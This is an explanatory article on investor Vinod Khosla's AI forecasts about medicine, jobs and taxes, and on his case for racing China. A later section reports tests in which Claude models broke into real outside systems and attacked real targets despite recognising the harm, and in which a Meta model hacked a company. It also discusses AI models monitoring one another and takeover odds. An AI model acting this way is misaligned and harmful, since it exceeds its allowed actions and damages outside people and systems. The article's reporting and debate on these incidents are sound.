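# Vinod Khosla's AI optimism and his case against open-sourcing frontier models

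## Who is Vinod Khosla, and how did he come to his views on AI?

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-born American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982, founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures in 2004, and in 2019 became the first institutional investor in OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. He has written about artificial intelligence since 2012. He expects AI to take over most human work and make goods and expertise nearly free. He regards a Chinese lead in AI as a much larger danger than an AI that escapes human control. In 2024 he publicly argued against releasing the most capable models for anyone to download.

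Khosla grew up in a home with no telephone or television and moved to the United States in 1976, he recalled in Fortune's March 2026 interview *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be*. He took a master's degree in biomedical engineering and then an MBA at Stanford. He co-founded Daisy Systems, which made design software for electrical engineers, in 1980 and Sun two years later, according to the biography in This Week in Startups' *Vinod Khosla on future of AI & robotics* (2017). In 1987 he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he helped create Juniper Networks, an internet equipment maker that returned about 2,500 times the money invested. He was a general partner there before he set up his own firm, according to Harvard Medical School's *A discussion with Vinod Khosla, Founder Khosla Ventures*.

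Khosla presents this career as a series of technological shifts, from the microprocessor to the browser to the iPhone. In Khosla Ventures' 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he argues that AI differs in kind from earlier tools because it multiplies the human brain rather than serving it, much as steam engines multiplied muscle. He also recalls that large telecommunications companies dismissed the internet technology behind Juniper, and he has expressed suspicion of incumbents in most of what he has written since.

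### The OpenAI investment and his other AI bets

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers release models with open weights, which means they publish the trained numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call this "open source". Other developers keep the weights private, and outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's service or licensed partners. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work.

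Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019 at a $1 billion valuation. The investment was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and it went to what he described as a nonprofit. He sent his fund's investors an apology letter, the only one in the firm's history, acknowledging how foolhardy the decision looked. He told Fortune that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had promised a billion dollars and then withdrawn because he wanted control. Khosla adds that he was not privy to those disputes, over which Musk later sued.

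Khosla gives two reasons for going ahead with the investment. The first is that the consequences would be enormous if AI worked, so even an unlikely success justified the price. The second is political, in that he wanted another AI effort in the West. Google had strong AI, but the Chinese company Baidu had opened a laboratory nearby and was hiring away Google's researchers.

Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, reported in March that a new financing round valued OpenAI at $780 billion, 780 times the 2019 figure. Khosla's firm has gained less than that multiple because later investors diluted its share. Khosla still profits if OpenAI's closed models stay ahead, so his case against open weights serves his own interest. That interest does not fully explain his position, however, because he published his worries about China and open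 research in 2017, before he had any stake in OpenAI.

His other investments follow his forecasts. In medicine he backed AliveCor, which makes a phone attachment that records the heart's electrical activity, and Ginger.io, which monitors mental-health patients through their phone use. He also backed Zebra Medical Vision, whose software read scans in India for a dollar, as he told Xconomy in *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017). By 2014 his firm was funding companies trying to automate weeding fields, moving goods in warehouses and cooking hamburgers. He now expects a household robot to cost a few hundred dollars a month, about as much as a car. Widespread use of such machines would require a lot of electricity, and Khosla Ventures has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company trying to build fusion power plants. Khosla expects fusion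 and other new sources to make energy almost free after 2040.

In the 2024 essay, Khosla describes an AI "hype cycle" and predicts that most AI ventures will lose money, while a small number will make more than all the others lose. He had applied the same reasoning to digital health years earlier. Venture funds rely on the same arithmetic. If a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, loses everything in 95 of them and makes 30 times its money on the other five, it ends with $150 million. Khosla can therefore believe that AI is both a bubble and a revolution. He can also grow rich even if most of his individual guesses are wrong, so his returns are weak evidence that his forecasts are accurate.

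### From doctors to the whole workforce

Khosla's public argument about AI began with a skiing accident. He told Xconomy that he tore a knee ligament in Utah in December 2011, took his scan to three doctors and got three different recommendations. He had already been looking at health care in India and had concluded that no budget would be large enough to train all the doctors needed there. He wrote *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* in bed, and the technology site TechCrunch published it in January 2012.

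Khosla starts the essay with an ordinary appointment. The patient describes symptoms, a nurse takes measurements, and within 15 minutes the doctor usually makes a routine diagnosis and prescribes a standard treatment. He argues that a phone could take many of the measurements, and that software could hold the patient's full history along with more research than any doctor remembers. He expected the software to begin by giving second opinions, then to assist doctors, and finally to give the first opinion itself. Within 10 to 15 years, he thought, a descendant of Apple's assistant Siri would offer an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's. Eventually software would meet 90 to 99 percent of medical needs without the average doctor, although the best 10 or 20 percent of doctors would still be needed for at least two decades, partly to improve the software.

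This essay does not contain the claim that machines will replace 80 percent of what doctors do, though readers often trace it there. Khosla made a claim of that kind in August 2012 at a conference in San Francisco. Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who attended, reported it in *Vinod Khosla* as a prediction that technology would replace 80 percent of doctors. Khosla then applied the figure to tasks, writing in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do* that computers would "eventually" take over that share of the work and that physicians would not disappear. He explicitly drew the distinction again in a 110-page paper in September 2016.

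The two versions differ greatly. If software takes over 80 percent of each doctor's tasks, the number of doctors might fall by four-fifths, or it might stay level while each doctor sees many more patients. Khosla expected fewer doctors in the long run, with those who remain spending more time with patients. In MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014), he said that if comfort and ethical judgment were the human part of care, hospitals should choose "the most humane humans" for it, and that medical schools do not select such people.

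Much of his evidence concerns how inconsistent doctors are. In one study he cites, a group of cardiologists split evenly on whether to recommend surgery for a patient, and two years later 40 percent of them reversed their answer on the same data. Such results show that there is room for a better method, but not that software supplies it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and prominent advocate of digital medicine, wrote in a reply carried by HIT Consultant (2012) that he agreed with Khosla about the technology but rejected the idea of replacing 80 percent of doctors. A critic in The New Atlantis objected that Khosla had mistaken the brief urgent-care visit for medicine as a whole. That objection fits the 2012 essay, which says little about patients with several illnesses or about long-term treatment.

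In 2014 Khosla extended the argument from doctors to everyone else in a Forbes essay on abundance and income disparity, which his firm's website carries under the heading *The Case for Intelligent Failure to Invent the Future*. Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing out that past inventions created jobs as well as destroying them. Khosla replied that those inventions raised the value of human labor because they needed people to operate them, and education taught people how. He argued that if machines exceed human judgment, people will have little left to add, and retraining will help only a few. He expected the top 10 to 20 percent of each profession to prosper and doubted that the rest could compete. He also expected labor to lose value relative to capital, and even more relative to ideas.

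Khosla was already arguing with Marc Andreessen, a fellow venture capitalist who later opposed him over open models. Andreessen had described a world in which machines supply every material need for free and people turn to art, science and exploration. Khosla thought such a world was possible but asked who would be able to take part in it under existing rules. He wrote that redistribution would probably be necessary as a last resort, but he preferred to first change the many tax and employment rules that quietly favor capital or labor. He offered this as speculation and warned against taking drastic national measures too early.

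The same disagreement surfaced in *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, a conversation that Khosla's firm released in early July 2014. In the late 1990s Khosla had tried and failed to persuade the managers of the search company Excite to buy Google for about $350,000. Now he wondered whether machines might replace more than half of today's jobs. Page was sympathetic. He guessed that meeting everyone's basic needs took less than 1 percent of the work people do, worried that many people are unhappy with nothing to do, and suggested shorter working weeks to share out the remaining jobs. Brin disagreed about the near term, saying that the need for labor moves from one place to another because people always want more things or more entertainment. Khosla, looking 40 years ahead, found it hard to imagine a society that would not have to support half its population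 without work.

In 2017, Khosla wrote about the dangers of AI in *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons*. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of machines that overpower humanity. Khosla thought that scenario was worth discussing, but he considered AI in the hands of governments and criminals a nearer and more serious threat. He saw a strong chance that within a decade bots would flood public debate or phone members of Congress in thousands of invented voices. He also described an "economic war" between nations. Google, Facebook and Western universities published their methods, and he thought authoritarian states probably would not, so technology would flow from the West to those states but not back. His tentative remedies included limits on investment in American AI companies from outside NATO, and government investment in AI for national security. He did not propose ending open publication,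 and he doubted that democracies would be willing to give it up.

### How the medical forecast has fared

Medicine is the best place to check Khosla's record because he attached dates to his claims there. He told Xconomy in 2017 that he calls everything he writes "speculation, not prediction", but some of his statements are specific enough to test.

The deadline for Khosla's 2012 forecast of a phone assistant far more accurate than the average physician falls between 2022 and the start of 2027. Half of it has come true, since anyone can now describe symptoms and test results to a chatbot and get a detailed opinion. It is harder to tell whether that opinion is far better than an average doctor's, and employment figures cannot settle the question. In *The Reinvention of Medicine*, Khosla gave automated systems 15 to 20 years to displace "up to" 80 percent of physicians' medical work. The essay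 appears to date from about 2014, which puts that deadline between 2029 and 2034. In a set of slides titled *2030*, he gave 2030 as the date for the idea, with a question mark.

He was bolder about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In a 2017 podcast he said that AI would make them obsolete within five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist: Radiologists are 'toast' due to AI*. In June 2019 he told an audience in Toronto that any radiologist still practicing in ten years "will be killing patients every day". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had similarly advised medical schools to stop training radiologists (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

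The five-year forecast was wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 radiologists employed in the United States in May 2023, a year after they were supposed to be obsolete. Arizona State University's career guide *Radiologists* lists about 32,450 jobs in 2025 and projects 34,120 by 2035. The difference between the two counts is well within the first count's margin of error, so they do not establish growth, but they rule out a collapse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025 and that demand for them was rising.

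Radiologists have kept their jobs while hospitals bought AI. MedScout, which sells medical market data, concluded in November 2026 that a shortage of radiologists was leading hospitals to buy AI to get through more scans, not to replace radiologists. It also concluded that insurers' payment rules decide which tools spread, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Some tools even add work, because radiologists must check whether every abnormality the software flags is real, as Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, pointed out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

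The best evidence that AI improves the work itself comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

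These results give Khosla's 2019 remark some support, since a screening program without AI probably misses cancers that it could have found. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it cannot show that patients would be safer with software alone. The cut in workload is more relevant to his claim about tasks. If the number of scans stayed fixed, 44 percent less reading would eventually mean fewer radiologists. Where hospitals are short of radiologists, the same saving lets the existing staff read more scans. The saving is also limited to 44 percent of the reading in one unusually repetitive part of one specialty, which is far less than 80 percent of what doctors do.

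## What does he expect AI to do to jobs, prices and incomes?

Khosla expects AI to make expertise nearly free, then physical labor, and eventually most goods. He also expects wages to fall relative to income from capital, so most people will share in the abundance only if governments redistribute it. He made the full argument in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* in September 2024. He has since brought its most important date forward by almost two decades and added a detailed tax plan.

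### From cheap expertise to cheap goods

Khosla starts by comparing AI with the steam engine, and thinks AI will let people draw on expertise that no human has to supply. An oncologist sees a limited number of patients and cannot remember the last 5,000 papers on one type of breast cancer. Software can serve one more patient for little more than the cost of the computing, so he expects the price of medical, legal and engineering advice to fall close to zero. Robots would lower the price of manual labor in the same way, perhaps five to ten years later. He also expects AI to find copper, lithium and cobalt faster than industry uses them, which would make materials cheaper too.

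Khosla repeats his 2014 argument that labor will lose value relative to capital and ideas once machines can do a whole job alone. He adds that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled workers, which reduces the extra pay for skill. The average income could rise while the median, the income of the person in the middle, falls. Khosla wants policy to raise both, and he thinks universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to every citizen, may be the best way.

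He cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 as an example of cheap goods without such a policy. Chinese imports lowered American prices, but factory workers lost their jobs and the government did little for them. Khosla expects AI to lower prices even more. People who lose their wages would benefit only if they had some other income.

He expects the change to come in stages, counted from 2024. For the first ten years, a typical professional would supervise four or five AI "interns" and produce two to five times as much, though life might not feel very different for the first five. Between 10 and 25 years out, AI would take over whole jobs, which he says "could be very messy". Farming took three generations to fall from over 40 percent of the American workforce in 1900 to 4 percent in 1970, and he expects AI to change work much faster. He expects a three-day working week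 in 10 to 20 years. He thinks an economy in which people work only because they want to is at least 25 years out, and his income projections extend to 50 years.

Khosla expects every child in such an economy to have a nearly free AI tutor for any subject at any hour. Because children would not grow up needing a job to live, schools could help them explore their interests instead of preparing them for employment. He told Fortune (2026) that not having to work would give coming generations more time for what matters to them and a broader sense of what they could do.

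Khosla allows that people may keep doing some work that AI could do. He writes that some societies may reserve jobs for people even where AI performs better, and that each country will decide this for itself. Customers may also prefer human work, as many already prefer handmade goods. These exceptions make his forecast more plausible but harder to test, because a country that still had many working doctors in 2049 would not contradict it.

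### Do the numbers hold up?

Khosla's best-known estimate is that AI will be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs. If all jobs count equally and AI barely touches the other 20 percent, that is about 64 percent of all work. He does not derive the estimate from data on particular occupations.

The effect on employment depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. In Khosla's example, about a million American doctors earning $300,000 to $400,000 each cost roughly $350 billion a year. If AI cuts the price of their expertise by 90 percent, the same care costs $35 billion, and spending stays at $350 billion only if patients use ten times as much. Increases like this can happen, and economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases in which more efficient use of a resource raises total use of it. Khosla expects demand to grow in preventive and mental health care, where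 many people now go without. But cheaper surgery does not increase the number of broken legs, and companies do not need ten times as many audits. He concludes that industries will differ and that there is too little data to predict how.

Even a tenfold rise in use would not by itself protect doctors' incomes. The money would go to whoever sells the AI service, unless the additional patients also needed human doctors. Radiologists have done well so far, since hospitals have used software to process more scans and still want more radiologists.

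Khosla's income projection relies on compound growth. An economy that grows 5 percent a year for 50 years becomes about 11.5 times as large, which would raise American output per person from roughly $85,000 to $975,000. At 2 percent it becomes 2.7 times as large, and output per person reaches about $229,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 5 percent. Khosla also applies an economy-wide growth rate to output per person, which works only if the population stays constant. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that GDP could fall while people consume more, because prices will drop so far. This is consistent with his income projection only if he is measuring that income in today's prices.

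The robot forecast requires much faster growth. Khosla imagines a million two-legged robots in 10 years and a billion in 25, which means growth of about 58 percent a year for 15 years, or a doubling roughly every 18 months. Software can spread that fast because copies cost almost nothing, but each robot needs motors, a battery and a place on a production line. Khosla thinks the industry could become larger than carmaking.

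### A forecast that has moved closer

In 2024 Khosla expected AI to be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs "over the next 25 years", or by about 2049. In March 2026 he expected this "starting in about 2030", according to Lichtenberg's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026). City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* still gave the 25-year estimate that month. By June he was "certain" that AI would do this work "faster than most believe", as he wrote in a Financial Times article that the website Kritik Bakis reprinted as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026).

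Part of the shift may come from the 2030 date covering only when AI becomes capable of the work. In the 2024 essay he used 25 years both for what AI could do and for how far it would displace people, and displacement should take longer.

He has also brought forward his price forecast. In 2024 he guessed that in 25 years or more, a person earning $40,000 could buy more than someone on $400,000 can today. He now predicts that $10,000 in 2040 could buy more than $100,000 does now, including a house, education, food and health care. Both forecasts imply a 90 percent fall in prices, but the new one requires prices to fall about 15 percent a year instead of about 9 percent. Health care and education could become much cheaper if AI does most of the work. Housing is a harder case because even if robots build the houses, they cannot add land in the cities where people want to live. Rapid deflation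 would also hurt borrowers, who would owe the same mortgage payments on shrinking incomes.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure of how much paid work AI can do today. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That rise over 13 months makes a date near 2030 believable for much of the work people do on computers. The index covers only projects that a freelancer can complete remotely, so it doesn't test his claims about farm workers or assembly lines.

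Employers have not yet cut jobs on the scale he expects. Americans started about 63 million jobs in 2025 and left about 63 million, according to *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* by Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors simple taxes with low rates. They cite the numbers to show how easily the labor market absorbs change, but equal numbers of hires and departures also mean that total employment hardly grew. The trading firm Citadel Securities noted in early 2026 that demand for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, even though AI is unusually good at writing code. These figures do not yet support Khosla's forecast, but they do not refute it either, because he expects the disruption to begin in 2030.

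None of his main economic forecasts has reached its date:

| Forecast | Year made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A free AI doctor with more expertise than any human doctor | 2026 | 2028–2029 |
| AI able to do 80 percent of 80 percent of jobs | 2026 (earlier version 2024) | about 2030 (earlier version about 2049) |
| One million two-legged robots | 2024 | 2034 |
| A three-day working week | 2024 | 2034–2044 |
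| 50 million Americans re-employed as very small business owners | 2026 | 2035 |
| $10,000 buys more than $100,000 did in 2026 | 2026 | 2040 |
| One billion two-legged robots | 2024 | 2049 |
| Output of about $1 million per person | 2024 | 2074 |

Khosla's forecast of a free doctor will be the first to be tested. Fortune (2026) reported that he described it at a Washington forum in March 2026 as a project "doable in the next two, three years". He was describing what the United States could build, so the forecast could also fail if no government or company chooses to pay for it.

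### Could his tax plan pay for itself?

In 2024 Khosla repeated his earlier warning against drastic national measures and preferred small policy changes over the following decade, but by early 2026 he was proposing a large one. In posts on X covered by TechSpot, he asked whether the government should stop taxing capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at lower rates than wages. The extra revenue would let the government abolish federal income tax for everyone earning under $100,000, starting in 2030. He called the exchange "tax neutral" and said it would help 123 million people (Gioino, 2026, *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*). He has also suggested UBI, taxes on robots and AI, and a national wealth fund modeled on Norway's, which invests the country's oil income.

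Gioino's guess that the swap would cost $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion is several times too high. Americans filed about 123 million returns with incomes under $100,000 in 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Burden* (2026), although married couples often file jointly. Those returns owed $277 billion, or 13 percent of all federal income tax.

The swap would end the lower tax rates on capital gains and dividends, which will cost the government an estimated $252 billion in 2026. The estimate is from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, as cited in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. Ending the lower rates would cover about nine-tenths of what the exempted taxpayers owed in 2022, if investors kept selling assets as before.

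Khosla's tax swap would probably lose money if it left the current tax rule for inherited assets in place. An investor owes tax on a gain only after selling, so a higher rate is a reason to wait. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* predicts that sales would decline and says that receipts could even fall. Investors can also wait until they die, because heirs may treat an asset's value on that date as its purchase price, which eliminates the tax on any earlier gain. The Joint Committee estimates that this rule costs $73 billion a year. If Khosla's plan also ended the rule, it would raise more money and remove much of the reason to wait.

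The $100,000 limit could also make a small raise cost someone thousands of dollars, if people just above it owed tax on all their income. Congress could avoid this by exempting the first $100,000 of everyone's income, but then another 38 million better-off households would get the cut. Even at the 7.7 percent average rate that the $50,000 to $100,000 group pays, their cut would add about $295 billion, roughly doubling the cost.

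In his June article, Khosla lowered the income limit to $75,000 and gave people who lose work to AI first claim on the money. The tax cut would use what remains. This fixes a weakness in the original plan, since people with no wages gain nothing from an income tax cut. But his new figures are too optimistic. He expects $400 billion a year from capital gains, well above the Joint Committee's $252 billion, and says that Americans earning under $75,000 pay only about $75 billion in income tax. The bottom half of earners, with incomes below $53,801, paid 3.3 percent of all income tax in 2023, according to the National Taxpayers Union. The Tax Foundation puts the total at $2.14 trillion, so the bottom half alone paid about $71 billion. Khosla's figure leaves only about $4 billion for everyone earning between $54,000 and $75,000.

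He would also add a 20 percent tax on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. He expects it to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years, which would require $750 billion to $1 trillion of taxable revenue. Bunn and Muresiano object that such a tax penalizes companies for adopting a useful technology. They prefer existing taxes, whose revenue will rise if AI companies earn large profits and investors sell their shares. Khosla says he dislikes taxing innovation too, but he considers this tax necessary if AI destroys the wages that payroll taxes depend on.

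Khosla thinks all this could bring in close to a trillion dollars a year by the late 2030s. That is much less than the income he expects Americans to lose, which is most of the $15 trillion they earn from labor. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 trillion. Free medical care, tutoring and legal help would reduce what people need, and a wealth fund holding shares in AI companies could eventually pay them dividends. But during the decade he expects to be most chaotic, the revenue he estimates would cover less than a third of the income he says people could live on.

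### Objections to his economics

Many economists doubt that the jobs will disappear at all. Citadel Securities argued that past jumps in productivity expanded output and raised real incomes. Deutsche Bank's research institute used its own AI tool to forecast that 92 million jobs will vanish and 170 million new ones will appear by 2030. Bunn and Muresiano point out that workers and owners of capital have kept roughly stable shares of national income through a century of labor-saving inventions. They think AI could bring shorter working weeks instead of unemployment.

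Khosla accepts most of this history. He allows that AI may create new jobs for 5 to 20 years, and he expects the 50 million new small business owners to sell crafts and personal services that customers value because a human provides them. He disagrees about what happens when a machine can also do the new jobs. Past inventions cannot settle that, because none could do most mental work. A lasting fall in labor's share of income would be good evidence for his view, but Bunn and Muresiano are right that it has not yet appeared.

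Another objection is that even if his forecast is right, people who lose their wages may be unable to buy the cheap goods. In February 2026 the financial newsletter Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and the companies lose customers. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the stock market falls 38 percent from its peak. Citrini offered this as a thought exercise, but the mechanism is a problem for Khosla. His answer is that the government must give people money to spend, so the payments have to begin at about the time the wages disappear. If Congress acts several years late, Citrini's spiral could start before the abundance Khosla predicts.

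Critics also object that the billionaires promising abundance to everyone else own the companies that would produce it. Khosla is open to that charge because he has a stake in OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) noted in April that a policy paper from the company overlapped with his proposals. His tax plan would cost him money too, since it would raise the rate on his own capital gains. However, he told Fortune (2026) that he opposes California's proposed 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth and would rather change the federal tax on capital gains. A wealth tax would apply to shares he still holds, while his plan would tax him only when he sells them.

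Khosla is more cautious than some other rich optimists about whether the public will benefit. In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). One commenter called the idea "beyond ridiculous" because police officers and nurses will not work for free. That objection is stronger against Musk than against Khosla, who wants the state to keep giving people money.

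Khosla is confident that politics will permit it because, he says, capitalism exists "by permission of democracy" and people will revoke that permission if capitalism leaves 80 percent of them behind. But as he points out, American democracy did little for the factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports. AI might produce a different response because it threatens far more voters, including lawyers, doctors and bankers with political influence. Khosla expects AI and jobs to be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election.

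## Why does he rank China above rogue AI as a danger?

Khosla believes that the country that leads in AI will gain enough economic power to spread its political system, and that China would use that power against democracies. He accepts that an AI could escape human control, but he thinks this is far less likely than China taking the lead. He concludes that slowing AI development would be riskier than continuing it.

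Khosla told the Semafor journalist Albergotti (2023) that countries such as Rwanda and even Brazil cannot afford to build their own frontier models, so they will depend on another country's. The country leading in AI could supply them with nearly free AI doctors and tutors and gain influence in return. He called the contest "higher stakes than a war" because he thinks it will determine whether Western or Chinese values are spreading in 2050.

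In *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, Khosla describes how China might use a lead in AI. He thinks its telecommunications networks and TikTok would let it watch people in more than 100 countries, and he imagines Chinese bots influencing Western voters in private conversations. He also expects China to adopt AI faster than the West, because its government can force the change on workers while Western countries may resist losing jobs. He thinks China will become more desperate, and so more dangerous, if an aging population and heavy debts weaken it over the next decade.

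Economic leadership brings influence, but Khosla's argument depends on it bringing a great deal. American companies led the world in software for decades, yet China did not become a democracy. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes a similar argument by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

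The American lead over China in AI is small enough to lose easily, as Khosla warns. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. But the United States could also easily regain a lead that short.

Bauschard also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. This question is difficult for Khosla because his case for racing assumes that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, yet he also argues against panic on the assumption that it will remain obedient. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, told a hearing in December 2026 that the risks "could not be greater" whether America wins or loses, according to Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress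 must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*.

Others worry that an American victory would leave too much power with a few technology executives. In his May 2025 slides, Khosla responds by asking who is scarier, Mark Zuckerberg or Xi Jinping. He argues that executives depend on customers, shareholders and boards, and that none is likely to own close to a controlling interest. Zuckerberg is a poor example because he controls most of the votes at Meta. Even so, Meta's users can leave and American courts can rule against it, while Chinese citizens have no comparable check on Xi.

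### A change of tone

In December 2023 Khosla told a Fortune conference that sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid was. He called this risk "sort of not worthy of a conversation" and said China was a higher risk by "orders of magnitude" (Robison 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla*).

By September 2024 Khosla sounded more worried. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he called a malevolent, independent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and wrote that people must take it seriously. He also accepted that AI might improve so quickly that people lose control of it. But in the same essay he called the risk small and still ranked it far below China. He kept that ranking in his 2025 slides, where he wrote that the real nightmare was "losing to bad regimes, not rogue code".

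His word "sentient" makes the danger sound more exotic than it is. An AI without feelings or malice could cause a disaster by pursuing an ordinary goal in a way its makers did not foresee, and preventing this is the goal of much safety research.

### Six million children

In his most emotive argument, Khosla weighs a "remote possibility" that AI kills six million people against the "certainty" that six million children die preventable deaths every year. He takes the figure for child deaths from research that The Lancet published about 20 years before his essay. That research found that better basic care could prevent 63 percent of child deaths in the 42 countries where most of them occurred.

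Far fewer children die now. United Nations agencies estimated that 4.8 million children under five died from all causes in 2023, so preventable deaths can no longer total six million. If 63 percent of those deaths were preventable, that would be about three million. An AI doctor alone could not prevent all of them, since many of these children need vaccines, mosquito nets or clean water.

The number for rogue AI is misleading too, because people who fear rogue AI mostly fear that it would kill everyone. A 0.075 percent chance of killing all eight billion people is six million expected deaths. To match three million children's deaths, the chance would only have to be about 0.04 percent. Khosla could reply that the children's deaths recur every year. Over 20 years they would total 60 million, which is the expected toll of a 0.75 percent chance of killing everyone. That is still a small probability,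 and the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Khosla considers rogue AI as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid, but he does not say how he arrived at that estimate. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from craters and telescope surveys, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs strike about once in 100 million years, which is roughly a one-in-a-million chance per century, or 8,000 expected deaths. If rogue AI were that unlikely, Khosla would easily win the argument that China is the greater danger.

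His comparison also assumes a choice between having AI and not having it, when the dispute is about how fast to develop it. Suppose AI would save all three million children a year and a six-month delay postponed all of that benefit. The delay would lead to 1.5 million deaths, but it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points. It is uncertain whether a delay would reduce the risk that much, especially if China did not join it, and counting child deaths does not resolve that uncertainty.

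Khosla cites several researchers as reassurance. He reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an AI takeover vastly overstated. He also cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thinks people can control AI if they build it to be uncertain about what they want and to keep checking with them. Russell proposes this as an alternative to how companies build AI now. Russell also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported California's AI safety bill in 2024.

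Khosla cites Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, for the view that aligning AI with human aims is a solvable problem. Christiano does think so, but in *My views on "doom"* (2023) he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. That number is a personal guess, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Still, neither Russell nor Christiano agrees with Khosla that the risk is remote.

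### Would a capable AI follow directions?

Khosla gives two more reasons to worry less about rogue AI. He argues that critics cannot consistently fear a brilliant machine that misunderstands directions, because an AI is either powerful enough to understand and follow them or it is not. He also expects there to be many competing AIs, and thinks they are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the first argument. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Claude model's attack on a real software project. When researchers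 replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a model can evidently recognize what people would object to and still do it.

These incidents show that understanding does not guarantee obedience, which Khosla denies, but they were far from an attempt to overthrow humanity. The institute had switched off some safeguards, newer Claude models attacked less often, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the cases it examined.

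His argument from many AIs is more plausible, since one model can watch another for bad behavior. Such monitoring works best if the models fail in different ways. But companies train their models by similar methods on similar data, and CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked a company during a test. Many AIs could also harm people without conspiring, for example if rival companies all gave them too much freedom to keep up with each other.

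### The pause letter and the OpenAI board

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted time to agree on shared safety rules. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signers included prominent AI researchers.

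Khosla responded to the letter calling for a pause by telling Bloomberg, "We need to win this race," in a May 2023 interview carried by Stars and Stripes. He said China had an advantage because it could take more risks and make more errors. He also said he "80%" suspected that Musk, who had signed the letter, wanted a slowdown to give himself time to catch up. The suspicion was reasonable, since Musk had just set up his own AI company, but it did not explain why academics with no company to protect had signed. Khosla was open to the same kind of suspicion, because a pause would have hurt his stake in OpenAI.

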